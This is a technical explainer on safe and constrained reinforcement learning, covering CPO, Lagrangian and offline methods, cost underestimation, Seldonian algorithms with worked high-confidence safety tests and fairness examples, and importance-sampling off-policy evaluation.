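The left-hand side of the constraint is a straight-line forecast of the new policy's cost, based on states that the current policy visits. The forecast becomes less accurate as the new policy visits other states, so the trust region allows only policies whose action probabilities are close to the current ones. In the two-action problem, suppose p is 0.1 and one update may change it by at most 0.1. The first update takes p to 0.2. The second takes it only to 0.25, because any further increase would push the forecast cost over the limit.

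CPO computes its multiplier afresh at every update, so past violations don't accumulate in it. It also shortens any step that fails a check against its estimates. If a bad update has taken the policy so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region would satisfy the constraint, the next update ignores reward and only reduces the constraint cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far one ideal update can exceed d:

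J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2κ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here κ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy and then returning to the old one. This worst-case bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, κ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140, even though the discounted total cannot exceed 100 when the cost is at most 1 per step. The practical algorithm adds further approximations, so the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

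In the 2017 experiments, an early benchmark for the field, simulated bodies had to run in a circle without leaving a narrower safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. A point mass and a four-legged "ant" did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only the first, with five or ten random seeds for each combination. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five combinations. In most of them, the constrained cost also included the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state soon, which left a safety margin.

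A Lagrangian method usually finished training within the limit but often exceeded it along the way. In the ant's circle task, it stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run and the penalty weight could not rise fast enough to prevent violations. Fixed penalties did worse on this task. A weight of 1 produced policies that earned a high reward but far exceeded the limit, and with a weight of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward.

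A later paper, *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), reports that CPO tends to oscillate around the cost limit and overshoot it by a lot. This happens partly because the cost estimates are noisy and partly because the constraint affects an update only when the policy is already close to the limit. The paper's own method shapes the trust region to contain only safe policies, which turns updates away from the limit earlier.

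### Learning from recorded data

The methods above collect new episodes with each new policy, but a hospital or a car company may have years of records and no permission to experiment. Le and colleagues adapted the Lagrangian method to learn from such records alone, a setting called batch or offline learning. Each record contains a state, an action, the next state, and the reward and costs that followed.

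In every round, the algorithm first uses the records to learn a policy for the current price. It then has to estimate how much cost this policy would cause, although the policy has never acted. For this, Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q evaluation. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary Q_c and gives each record a target:

target = observed cost + γ Q_c(next state, the new policy's action there)

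The algorithm fits a new Q_c to these targets and repeats the process many times. The records supply the outcome of each action and the new policy determines the next action, so the estimates gradually shift to describe the new policy instead of the one that produced the data. If the estimated cost is too high, the algorithm raises the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) and starts another round. At the end it returns a mixture of the policies from all rounds, and the user draws one at random at the start of each episode. This random draw lets the method handle the cycle of one A and three Bs.

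Le and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid without falling into a hole. Using 5,000 recorded episodes, the algorithm had to find a policy whose discounted probability of falling in was at most 0.1, about three quarters of the level in the data. It met the limit throughout and reached the goal about as well as an unconstrained learner that could practise in the grid.

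The other task was to drive a racing car from raw images, using about 94,000 recorded steps. The limits on braking and on distance from the lane centre were each set at 75 per cent of the level for an unconstrained driver. The algorithm broke the braking limit in several early rounds but then met both limits. A simpler method that used the same Lagrange multipliers as fixed weights did not keep braking and distance from the lane centre at acceptable levels. In this task, fitted Q evaluation was also much more accurate than the importance-sampling estimates tested alongside it.

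Le and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the returned mixture comes close to satisfying each constraint. The proof assumes that the records cover the situations that new policies would reach, and that the chosen class of functions can represent the Q-functions involved. Le and colleagues acknowledge that engineers generally can't estimate how far the second assumption is from being true. Seldonian algorithms are meant to avoid such assumptions.

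Many later offline methods add a second constraint that keeps the new policy close to the one that generated the data, as *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) explains. Others let the user choose the cost limit after training. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains separate Q-networks for reward and cost. Its policy chooses actions using targets for the remaining reward and cost, and the program updates both targets after every step. If the target cost is 10 and the first step costs 2, the target for the rest of the episode is 8.

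*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also handles different limits with one method. Its main comparison covers three random seeds, three cost limits and 20 test episodes. A policy counts as unsafe if its average cost exceeds the limit. Tests of this size are good for comparing algorithms but can miss rare harms.

### A limit at the start or at every state

The condition J_c(π) ≤ d limits the expected cost from the start of an episode. A stricter rule allows only actions with Q_c(s, a) ≤ d at every state. In the two-action problem, this rules out A, because Q_c(A) is 1, and the return drops from 5.5 to 4. A milder version limits V_c(s), the average of Q_c over the policy's choices, and would still allow A a quarter of the time.

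With longer episodes, even the milder version can be much stricter than a limit on the expected cost from the start. Suppose 1 per cent of a robot's trips reach a crowded loading dock, where the expected remaining cost is 10. The dock adds only 0.1 to J_c, so the policy can still satisfy a limit of 0.25. The policy fails if the same limit applies at every state, because V_c in the dock is 40 times the limit. The robot has to learn to behave more safely there or to stay away. If it may end up in the dock whatever it does, and no behaviour there brings V_c down to 0.25, no policy satisfies the constraint.

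A single multiplier doesn't suit this kind of limit. The dock may need a high multiplier while an empty corridor needs none, so learners use a multiplier λ(s) for each state and usually train a neural network to predict it. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this makes oscillation worse. One cause is that a network generalises between similar states, so it can assign a high multiplier to safe areas just because they are near a hazard. The paper's solution includes a more immediate response to violations, much like the quadratic term above.

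### Why cost estimates tend to be too low

All these methods depend on a learned Q_c, and optimisation makes its errors worse. Suppose a robot has ten possible actions, each with a true expected cost of 0.3, and the limit is 0.25. Each estimate is wrong by 0.1 and is independently equally likely to be too high or too low. The estimates are correct on average, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) that at least one action has an estimated cost of 0.2. An optimiser that favours low cost will choose such an action, and the policy will appear to meet the limit even though its true expected cost is 0.3.

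The error can then spread, because learners usually estimate the value of one state from the estimated value of the next. Underestimating the cost of a dangerous state also makes the states that lead to it look safer. High-reward actions are a particular problem, because the learner would otherwise choose them and only their estimated cost would prevent it.

Wu and colleagues explain why errors in estimated cost harm a constrained learner more than errors in estimated reward. Reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, but the learner has to compare estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the true cost is 0.26, the estimate is 0.24 and the limit lies between them, this small error makes λ fall when it should rise.

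Experiments have found this bias in several kinds of algorithm. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost estimates of CPO and PID Lagrangian with average costs over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. Both algorithms consistently and significantly underestimated cost during training in a range of simulated environments. Using averages over 100 episodes as the reference, Wu and colleagues found severe underestimation in a Lagrangian learner that reuses data from its earlier policies. Such learners need fewer new episodes, but their old data match the current policy less well.

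One remedy is to add a margin for uncertainty. Wu and colleagues train several Q_c networks from different starting weights and use their average estimate plus k standard deviations. If five networks estimate 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, the average of 0.22 would pass a limit of 0.25. Adding the margin gives about 0.28 with k = 2, which fails, and about 0.23 with k = 0.5, which still passes. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar margin for fixed data, where the learner can't correct a mistake by trying the action. The margin rules out some safe policies. It can also be too small, because the networks are all trained on the same data and may make the same mistake.

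Gao and colleagues instead store unsafe states the learner has recently visited, and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. In their experiments, this significantly reduced violations during training while the return stayed close to that of other methods. Neither remedy replaces the test that a Seldonian algorithm requires, which uses data that played no part in choosing the policy.

### Safety during learning

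A method can run many unsafe policies before it ends with a safe one. In the two-action problem, a learner that starts at λ = 0 runs at least its first eight episodes at four times the limit. This is harmless in a simulator, but it matters if each episode involves a real machine near people.

Averaging over training can hide such violations. In the cycle of one A and three Bs, the average cost is exactly 0.25, even though one policy in four is far over the limit. Stradi and colleagues object to this averaging because avoiding a collision does not repair an earlier crash. They add up only the amounts by which policies exceed the limit, which total 0.75 per cycle.

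The guarantees an algorithm can offer under this stricter measure depend on what is known at the start. If we know only that some policy meets the limit, Stradi and colleagues can make the total violation grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If some policy meets the limit by some margin, the total stays below a constant, even when the learner has to find that policy. To satisfy the limit in every episode with high probability, the learner must be given such a policy and its expected cost in advance.

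The learner can then explore by mixing the known policy with an untried one. Suppose the known policy has an expected cost of 0.05 and the untried one could cost up to 1. Running the untried policy with a probability of 21 per cent keeps the expected cost of the episode at or below 0.25. As the learner gathers more information about the untried policy, it can often raise that probability. Wachi and Sui's 2020 algorithm, which applies a limit at every state, relies on similar knowledge because it starts in states that the designers know to be safe and works outwards.

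*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps every learning episode within the limit by planning for many possible versions of the environment. The algorithm draws a set of models of how the system might respond to its actions, and uses the data it collects to rule out implausible behaviour. It runs a policy only if the expected cost, plus a margin, is within d in every model. Each policy must also visit situations where the models are sufficiently uncertain. When no safe policy would provide enough new information, the algorithm stops exploring and returns the best policy it can find.

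With enough sampled models, at least one is likely to be close to the true model. Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy in every episode then has an expected cost of at most d. The proof assumes a known bound on the error of the initial model and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that bound. The guarantee covers only expected cost, so the cost of a single episode can still exceed d.

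In simulation, the method learned to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, with five random seeds for each task. It met the constraint at every iteration, while a version that relied on the average model broke the constraint in both tasks. The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions per second, to reach a goal behind a tyre. They used recorded drives to give it a starting policy. Over three seeds, the car improved on that policy and stayed within the limit on energy lost in collisions. The proof does not cover the car, because the researchers replaced the statistical models with a set of neural networks for that experiment.

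Mestres and colleagues use the policy update closest to the one that would most improve return, while letting cost rise only in proportion to the room left below the limit. Their theory covers a direct probability constraint, but in their humanoid and drone experiments from November 2026, this form tended to stall learning, possibly because a signal that only distinguishes safe episodes from unsafe ones gives little guidance. They used an expected-cost substitute instead. Chen and colleagues prove that a substitute of this kind lowers return by at most its multiplier times the permitted failure probability, so the loss is small when the constraint is easy to meet.

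Mestres and colleagues trained the humanoid in simulation to walk, squat and crawl in ten-second episodes, with limits on posture such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres high while squatting. They used five random seeds and ran the policies on the real robots without further training. For squatting, they compared their method with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and several penalty weights. Their method was safer than both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and it earned more reward than CPO and nearly the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian. A well-chosen penalty weight did about as well, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks. For the drone, raising the penalties made ordinary PPO unstable, while the constrained method kept the violation rate low throughout training.

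The theory also bounds violations during training, but the experiments did not meet its conditions. One condition is a minimum number of episodes for each update. For a policy with 100,000 parameters, gradient estimates between −1 and 1, an error allowance of 0.1 and a 1 per cent chance of failure at each update, this minimum is about 350 million.

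## How a Seldonian algorithm limits the chance of returning an unsafe policy

The constrained learners described so far look for a policy whose estimated cost is within a limit. A Seldonian algorithm must also keep the probability of returning an unsafe policy below a level the user sets in advance.

### Why the constraint applies to the algorithm

Thomas and colleagues write the designer's task as a Seldonian optimisation problem:

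maximise f(a) over all algorithms a in A, subject to Pr(g_i(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ_i for every i from 1 to n

As before, a(D) is the solution, such as a policy or a prediction rule, that algorithm a returns from dataset D. A is the set of algorithms the designer considers, and f(a) measures how useful algorithm a is, for example by the expected return of the policies it produces. Each of the n behavioural constraints has a measure of undesirable behaviour, g_i, and a permitted probability of failure, δ_i. Finding the most useful algorithm that satisfies all the constraints is generally intractable, so any algorithm that satisfies them counts as Seldonian.

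A fixed policy either meets the safety limit or does not, so its probability of being safe is 1 or 0, even if nobody knows which. Placing the constraint on the policy, by requiring it to be safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent, would therefore amount to requiring the designers to choose a safe policy, and they don't know which policies are safe.

An algorithm can have much more than a 5 per cent chance of returning an unsafe policy if it tests every possible policy on the data, keeps those that appear safe with 95 per cent confidence, and returns the most rewarding of them. Suppose there are 100 policies, all of them unsafe, and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing its test by luck. If the tests are independent, there is a 99.4 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) that at least one policy passes and the algorithm returns an unsafe policy.

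In general, the chance of returning an unsafe solution this way can be as high as min{1, δ|Θ|}, where |Θ| is the number of possible solutions. With ten policies and δ = 0.05, that is one half. For a neural network, |Θ| is so large that the formula gives 1, which is no protection. *SNPL* (2025) describes the same difficulty for policymakers who must choose among many candidate policies using noisy experiments and want to be sure that an apparent improvement is not just noise.

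The Seldonian constraint applies to the whole procedure, including the choice among policies. The policy the algorithm will return is unknown until the data are collected, so it makes sense to ask how likely that policy is to be unsafe.

### Two different probabilities

A behavioural constraint often contains two probabilities. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, a classifier decides whether a tumour is benign or malignant. The user might define g so that a classifier is acceptable if the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1 per cent. This limit applies to one classifier's errors across many tumours. The user also chooses δ, say 5 per cent, which limits how often the training algorithm returns an unacceptable classifier across many datasets. If 100 hospitals each collected their own data from the same population and ran the algorithm, we would expect at most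 about five to receive a classifier that exceeds the 0.1 per cent limit.

The user can lower the 0.1 per cent limit to make the classifier itself safer, or lower δ to be more confident that the classifier meets the limit. Either change usually requires more data.

δ limits the probability that a run returns an unsafe policy, and runs that return no policy count as safe. The probability that a returned policy is unsafe can therefore be higher than δ. Suppose an algorithm returns a policy in 10 of every 100 runs and "No Solution Found" in the other 90. With δ = 0.05, up to five of those ten policies could be unsafe without breaking the constraint.

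When there are several constraints, each δ_i applies only to its own constraint. If three constraints each have δ = 0.05, the chance that the returned policy violates at least one of them can be as high as 15 per cent. A user who wants all three to hold with 95 per cent probability can combine them into one constraint, where g is 0 if a policy satisfies all three and 1 otherwise.

### What the designer and the user each have to do

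Thomas and colleagues want to move the work of preventing harm from an algorithm's user to its designer. The designer has to prove, or at least make plausible, that the algorithm satisfies the inequality for every g in some broad class, and has to provide an interface through which users can describe what they consider undesirable. The user then supplies g and δ.

The user doesn't need to know the value of g for any particular policy. Someone watching recordings of a delivery robot can recognise a near miss, but cannot tell which of a neural network's thousands of weights would cause one. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, an introduction by the framework's developers, argues that machine-learning systems misbehave too often to blame on a few irresponsible users, so designers should ask how a different algorithm could have let the user avoid the harm.

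With a Seldonian algorithm, the user no longer has to tune a penalty weight or judge how far to trust a good result on a small dataset, but still has to choose a constraint function g that captures the harm, a sensible tolerance, and data that resemble the conditions in which the policy will run.

### Choosing a candidate

UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial, sets out the basic design:

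1. Split the data D into candidate data, D₁, and safety data, D₂.
2. Use D₁ to choose one candidate solution, θ_c. This is candidate selection.
3. Use D₂ to compute a high-confidence upper bound on g(θ_c) for each constraint. This is the safety test.
4. Return θ_c if every upper bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The guarantee comes entirely from steps 3 and 4. Suppose the candidate is unsafe, so g(θ_c) is above zero. The algorithm returns it only if the upper bound is zero or less, and so below the true value of g(θ_c). A valid bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. If the candidate is safe, or the algorithm returns nothing, there is no failure. The overall probability of failure is therefore at most δ, however good or bad the candidates are.

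This argument requires the algorithm to choose the candidate without using D₂. Otherwise, it could pick a policy because its results on D₂ were good by chance, as in the example of the 100 policies. With separate data, the algorithm tests only one policy on D₂, and luck in D₁ doesn't help that policy pass.

Candidate selection can't make the algorithm unsafe, but it determines whether the algorithm is useful. If it simply chose the policy with the highest estimated return, that policy would often fail the test. The algorithm therefore looks for the best policy among those that it predicts will pass. For one constraint, the condition is:

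mean(ĝ) + 2 × t × s / √|D₂| ≤ 0

The values ĝ are estimates of g(θ), one from each episode or data point in D₁, and s is their standard deviation. The safety data contain |D₂| items, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that depends on δ and |D₂|. The formula uses D₁ to predict the upper bound that the test will compute from D₂. The factor of 2 doubles the margin for error.

Suppose the algorithm splits 1,250 recorded episodes into 250 for candidate selection and 1,000 for the test. The user accepts harm in at most 5 per cent of episodes, with δ = 0.05. One policy earns a high return and causes harm in 9 of the 250 episodes, or 3.6 per cent. The factor of 2 raises its predicted upper bound from 4.6 to 5.5 per cent, so the search rejects a policy that would otherwise qualify. A policy with a lower return that causes harm in 5 of the 250 episodes has a predicted bound of 3.5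 per cent and remains eligible.

The extra caution is useful because a search through many policies tends to find one that looks safer in D₁, by chance, than it is. The policy with a measured rate of 3.6 per cent might have a true rate of 4.5 per cent, in which case it would probably fail on fresh data. UMass calls the doubling a "hack" and lists finding a more principled replacement as an open problem.

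How to split the data is another open problem. Too little candidate data leads the algorithm to choose poor candidates, while too little safety data makes the upper bound so loose that even good candidates fail the safety test. Thomas and colleagues' regression algorithms used 20 per cent of the data to select a candidate and the other 80 per cent to test it.

The search can be slow. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) presents RobinHood, a Seldonian algorithm for one-step decisions such as whether to approve a loan. *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits* (2025) criticises RobinHood for relying on black-box optimisation, which tries out solutions without using the structure of the problem and is hard to apply to large datasets with many variables. Thomas and colleagues also say that the amount of computation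 could be a concern with very large datasets. The safety test doesn't depend on the search method, so designers can replace the search without weakening the guarantee.

If there are only a few possible policies, the algorithm can test each one on all the data instead of splitting it. With l policies, each test is allowed at most a δ/l chance of passing an unsafe policy, so the chance that any unsafe policy passes is at most l × δ/l = δ. For example, if δ is 5 per cent and there are ten policies, the limit for each test is 0.5 per cent. The reinforcement learning algorithm in the 2019 paper works this way, which is why it starts from a short list.

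### A worked safety test

Suppose the candidate from the example above causes harm in 20 of the 1,000 held-out episodes, or 2 per cent, and that these episodes show how the candidate itself would behave. A prediction rule can easily be tested this way by running it on old records, but a new policy's behaviour has to be estimated from another policy's data. The tolerance is 5 per cent, so g(θ) is the true rate of harm minus 0.05. δ also happens to be 0.05.

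The observed rate is well below the tolerance, but the true rate could be higher. One way to allow for this is Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent values that lie within a known range. It gives this upper bound:

observed mean + b√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of episodes and b is the width of the range, which is 1 if every episode counts as either 0 or 1. The second term is √(2.996 / 2,000), or about 0.039. The upper bound on the rate of harm is therefore about 5.9 per cent. This is above 5 per cent, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

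Student's t-test uses the observed spread of the data instead of the widest possible range:

observed mean + t × s / √m

The standard deviation s is 0.14 and t is about 1.65, so the second term is about 0.007. The upper bound is 2.7 per cent, so the algorithm returns the candidate. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm would need at least 1,665 episodes to reach the same decision at the same rate of harm.

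The difference arises because Hoeffding's inequality must hold for every distribution within the range, including one where half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. Outcomes that are almost all 0 vary much less, and the t-test accounts for this lower variance. But the t-test assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is usually approximately true for large samples, by the central limit theorem, but rarely exactly true.

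Thomas and colleagues therefore call an algorithm Seldonian if it uses Hoeffding's inequality correctly, and quasi-Seldonian if it uses the t-test or another approximation that is reasonable but not strictly correct. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm's probability of failure is only approximately limited to δ. They also reject calling a t-test algorithm Seldonian on the condition that people apply it only to normally distributed averages. Real averages are almost never exactly normal, so that condition would fail in nearly every use.

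The size of the error depends on the data. With 1,000 episodes, the t-based test passes a policy if at most 39 of them are harmful. A policy whose true rate of harmful episodes is just above 5 per cent passes about 6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than δ allows. The Hoeffding test allows at most 11 harmful episodes. The same policy has less than a one in a billion chance of passing it, so this test is far stricter than the user asked for.

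The approximation can fail badly when there is little data. Suppose the safety data contain ten episodes and none is harmful. The observed standard deviation is zero, so the t-based upper bound is also zero and the candidate passes. As with the delivery robot's ten clean trips, a policy that causes harm in 10 per cent of episodes, twice the tolerance, would produce ten harmless episodes and pass 35 per cent of the time. The Hoeffding bound is 39 per cent, well above the 5 per cent tolerance, so the strict algorithm returns no policy.

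Other tests fall between these two. For yes-or-no outcomes, engineers can calculate an upper bound from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of harmful episodes exactly if the episodes are independent. For 20 harmful episodes in 1,000, the bound is about 2.9 per cent, so the candidate passes without any assumption of normality. The strict algorithm therefore needs so much data in this example partly because of the inequality it uses. For measurements that can take many values, Thomas and colleagues suggest a bound that adjusts to the observed variance, though they had not yet used it.

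A policy far over the limit is much less likely to pass than one just over it. With 1,000 episodes, a policy that causes harm in 10 per cent of them has less than a one in a billion chance of passing even the t-based test. The constraint does not limit how large a violation may be, but with this much data a test of the average would catch most large ones.

### Conditions made of several quantities

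The test above needs one estimate of g from each episode, and the average of these estimates must be correct in the long run. Some conditions don't allow this, such as the common rule of thumb in American employment law that one group's hiring rate must be at least 80 per cent of another's. This ratio can't be estimated from a single applicant's outcome, and dividing one observed rate by another gives a biased estimate.

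The interface described earlier, which lets users type a formula, avoids the problem by computing an interval for each simple quantity and combining the intervals. For the 80 per cent rule, the formula is:

g(θ) = 0.8 − min(W/M, M/W)

W and M are the rates at which women and men receive a positive decision. Suppose the candidate gives a positive decision to 450 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men in the safety data. The observed ratio of W to M is 0.9, which meets the requirement comfortably.

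The algorithm needs a lower and an upper limit for each rate, and all four must hold together with a probability of 95 per cent. It can ensure this by allowing each limit a 1.25 per cent chance of being wrong, which is a quarter of δ. With the t-test, the interval is 41.5 to 48.5 per cent for women and 46.4 to 53.6 per cent for men. W/M could be as low as 0.77, if the rate for women is at the bottom of its interval and the rate for men is at the top. M/W is at least 0.96, so it doesn't affect the result. The upper bound on g is about 0.03, which is above zero, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". If the same rates came from 2,000 women and 2,000 men, W/M would be at least 0.81 and the candidate would pass.

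The method works with addition, multiplication, division, absolute values, and maxima or minima, so it covers a wide range of conditions. Metevier and colleagues prove that RobinHood, which uses the method, returns an unfair solution with at most the probability the user specifies. The bounds are somewhat conservative because each added quantity takes a share of δ, which widens all the intervals, and because the calculation assumes that every error is in the most harmful direction at once. A ratio also has no useful bound if the interval for its denominator includes zero.

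### No Solution Found

Seldonian algorithms can exist for any dataset only because they are allowed to return "No Solution Found" (NSF). Thomas and colleagues treat NSF as another possible solution and set g(NSF) ≤ 0, so returning it never violates a constraint. (Their 2017 preprint reverses the inequality, which would make NSF a violation.) An algorithm that always returns NSF is therefore Seldonian but useless, and the designer's objective f should give it a low score.

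The option to return no solution works best when there is already an acceptable way of making decisions. If a warehouse has a working robot policy and the algorithm can't find a better one that passes the test, the warehouse can keep the old policy. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may be unsuitable when somebody has to act even though no candidate has passed.

UMass warns that a user who receives NSF and wants to adjust the algorithm and run it again must use entirely new safety data. Otherwise, the user ends up testing many policies on the same data, and each attempt gives another unsafe candidate a chance to pass by luck. UMass suggests adapting existing statistical methods for reusing test data safely.

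### Predicting the aptitude of job applicants

Most of the early evidence for Seldonian algorithms comes from prediction problems. Thomas and colleagues made up the hiring problem mentioned earlier so that they would know the true answer. An algorithm has to predict an applicant's aptitude from a number that describes the quality of their résumé. Applicants come from two equally large groups, and aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Résumé quality equals aptitude plus random noise. The algorithm isn't given a new applicant's group.

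The discrimination statistic is the average prediction error in group A minus the average error in group B. It can be zero even if one group has higher predictions, as long as the predictions are not systematically too high for one group and too low for the other.

Least squares regression, the standard way of fitting a line, performs badly by this measure. Given unlimited data, it predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score, because some of a high or low score is likely to be noise. The average applicant in group A has an aptitude of 1 but a predicted aptitude of 0.67, which is 0.33 too low. In group B, the average prediction is 0.33 too high, so the statistic is −0.67. Thomas and colleagues found the same average in 10,000 simulated datasets with 1,000 applicants each. More or better data would not help, because the groups are already equally large and the records accurate, and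 the discrimination results from minimising the squared error.

Thomas and colleagues required the statistic to lie between −0.1 and 0.1, with δ = 0.05. Their strict algorithm uses Hoeffding's inequality, and their quasi-Seldonian one uses the t-test. Both algorithms pair applicants from the two groups and calculate the difference between the errors for each pair. They then check that the average difference is above −0.1 and below 0.1, using half of δ for each check.

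The strict algorithm needed about 300,000 data points to return a solution more than half the time, and the quasi-Seldonian one needed about 10,000. (The preprint gives 500,000 and 1,500.) In 200 trials at each dataset size, the strict algorithm never returned a line that broke the limit, and the quasi-Seldonian one did so less than 5 per cent of the time. Regression with a fixed penalty always returned a line, but with small datasets that line often discriminated too much, even when the penalty weight was about right on average.

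Fairness by this definition makes the predictions less accurate. For a line through the origin, the statistic is twice the slope minus 2, so the slope has to be at least 0.95 to meet the limit. The average squared error then rises by more than a third, from about 0.67 to 0.91. No algorithm that fits such a line can meet the limit without this increase.

In the same example, a user can set constraints that are impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the user also wants the average predictions for the two groups to be within 0.1 of each other. The difference between them is twice the slope, so the slope can be at most 0.05. No line can have a slope both above 0.95 and at most 0.05, so a Seldonian algorithm should return NSF with high probability however much data it has.

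### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues also measured this statistic for the Brazilian grade predictions described earlier, where grades are on a four-point scale. Here the statistic is the average error for women minus the average error for men. Least squares regression had a statistic of −0.28, so its predictions were biased against women by more than a quarter of a grade point. The statistic was −0.27 for both a neural network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

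The quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the statistic to 0.03, within the limit of 0.05. It returned a solution every time, but its squared error was slightly higher. It lost less accuracy than in the hiring example, where the groups had been made very different.

Regression with a penalty weight of 1 came close to this result, with a statistic of −0.04, which is also within the limit. With a weight of 0.1, however, the statistic was −0.26, almost as bad as with no penalty. When Thomas and colleagues added the same penalties to the quasi-Seldonian algorithm, the statistic was 0.03 with a weight of 0.1 and 0.01 with a weight of 1, so a poor choice of weight no longer led to a discriminatory predictor.

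The comparison is better evidence of the size of the bias than of the reliability of the guarantee. For each student, the researchers trained every algorithm on data from the other 43,302 students and then predicted that student's grade. Any two of these training sets are almost identical, so the 43,303 runs are not independent tests of how often the algorithm fails.

Another experiment with the same students tested this more directly, by predicting whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0 under five definitions of fairness. For each training set size, the researchers drew 250 samples and checked the results on other students. Both the strict and the quasi-Seldonian algorithm broke the limits in fewer than 5 per cent of trials under every definition. With small samples, they often returned nothing or made less accurate predictions. With enough data, they were about as accurate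 as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair.

Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, the two existing fairness methods in the comparison, were at a disadvantage under some of the definitions because they were not designed for them. Fairlearn's code supported only two of the five definitions, so the researchers had it enforce one of those two in place of the other three. But when the training sets were small, both methods also returned unfair classifiers under definitions they were designed for. Neither has a step that withholds a classifier when there is too little evidence that it is fair.

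## Testing a new policy on old data, with insulin dosing as the example

Researchers cannot test a new policy on old records as directly as they can test a prediction rule, because a policy's actions change what happens next. If a patient took eight units of insulin before lunch, the records show the patient's blood sugar afterwards, but not what it would have been after ten units. Trying the new policy to find out could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

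Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how another would perform. The original Seldonian reinforcement learning algorithms do this by importance sampling, which gives extra weight to episodes in which the old policy acted as the new one would.

### Importance sampling for one decision

Suppose the delivery robot has taken the short corridor on half of its trips so far, and engineers want to know how many near misses it would have if it took that corridor on 90 per cent of trips. They have records of 1,000 trips. The 500 trips through the short corridor include 50 near misses, and the 500 through the long one include none.

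The new policy would take the short corridor 1.8 times as often as the old one (0.9/0.5) and the long one 0.2 times as often (0.1/0.5). The engineers therefore count each short trip 1.8 times and each long trip 0.2 times. The 50 near misses count as 90, so the estimated rate is 9 per cent. This is correct, since 90 per cent of trips would have a one-in-ten chance of a near miss.

To see why this works in general, let π₀ be the old policy, π the new one, and x(a) the expected outcome after action a. The old policy takes action a with probability π₀(a), so the weighted records average out in the long run to:

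Σ π₀(a) × [π(a) / π₀(a)] × x(a) = Σ π(a) x(a)

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the expected outcome under the new policy. The estimate from any one dataset may be too high or too low, but the estimates are correct on average.

### Importance sampling for a sequence

In a longer episode, the weight is the probability of the whole episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Each of these probabilities is a product of two kinds of factor: how likely the policy was to take each action, and how likely the surroundings were to respond as they did. The surroundings respond to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so their factors cancel. For an episode of T steps, the weight is:

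w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / π₀(a_T|s_T)]

Engineers multiply each episode's return or cost by its weight and average the results. They don't need a model of the environment, but they must know how likely the old policy was to take each recorded action.

The weights can become very uneven. Suppose there are two actions at each step, and the old policy takes each with probability 0.5, while the new policy takes its preferred action with probability 0.9. A ten-step episode has a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, if all ten actions are the preferred ones, but only about 0.006 if five are.

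The new policy would take its preferred action ten times in a row in 35 per cent of episodes, but the old policy does so in only one in 1,024. With 1,000 records, the engineers can expect about one such episode to represent more than a third of the new policy's behaviour, and there is a 38 per cent chance of having none. By a common rule of thumb, the 1,000 records give about as much information as seven episodes under the new policy. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) derives a bound whose margin for uncertainty likewise grows as the new policy departs from the old one.

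The old policy must also sometimes have taken every action that the new one would take. If the robot has never used the lift, no weighting of its records can show what happens there. Similarly, if a policy always acts the same way in a given situation, its records can't be used to evaluate any alternative. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, note that the estimate is biased when the old policy never took some of the new policy's actions. When outcomes cannot be negative, the missing episodes make the estimate too low. This errs on the side of caution when estimating reward, but makes a dangerous policy look safe when estimating harm.

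### Putting a bound on the estimate

A safety test needs a bound as well as an estimate, and large weights make the bound hard to get. The 2015 paper illustrates this with 100,000 simulated episodes of a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The researchers scaled the return to lie between 0 and 1, but the weighted return for a single episode could in principle be as high as 2.5 billion. The largest weighted return they observed was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

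Because of this huge range, Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95 per cent lower bound of −5,831,000 on a quantity that cannot be negative. A bound that also uses the observed variance gave −129,703.

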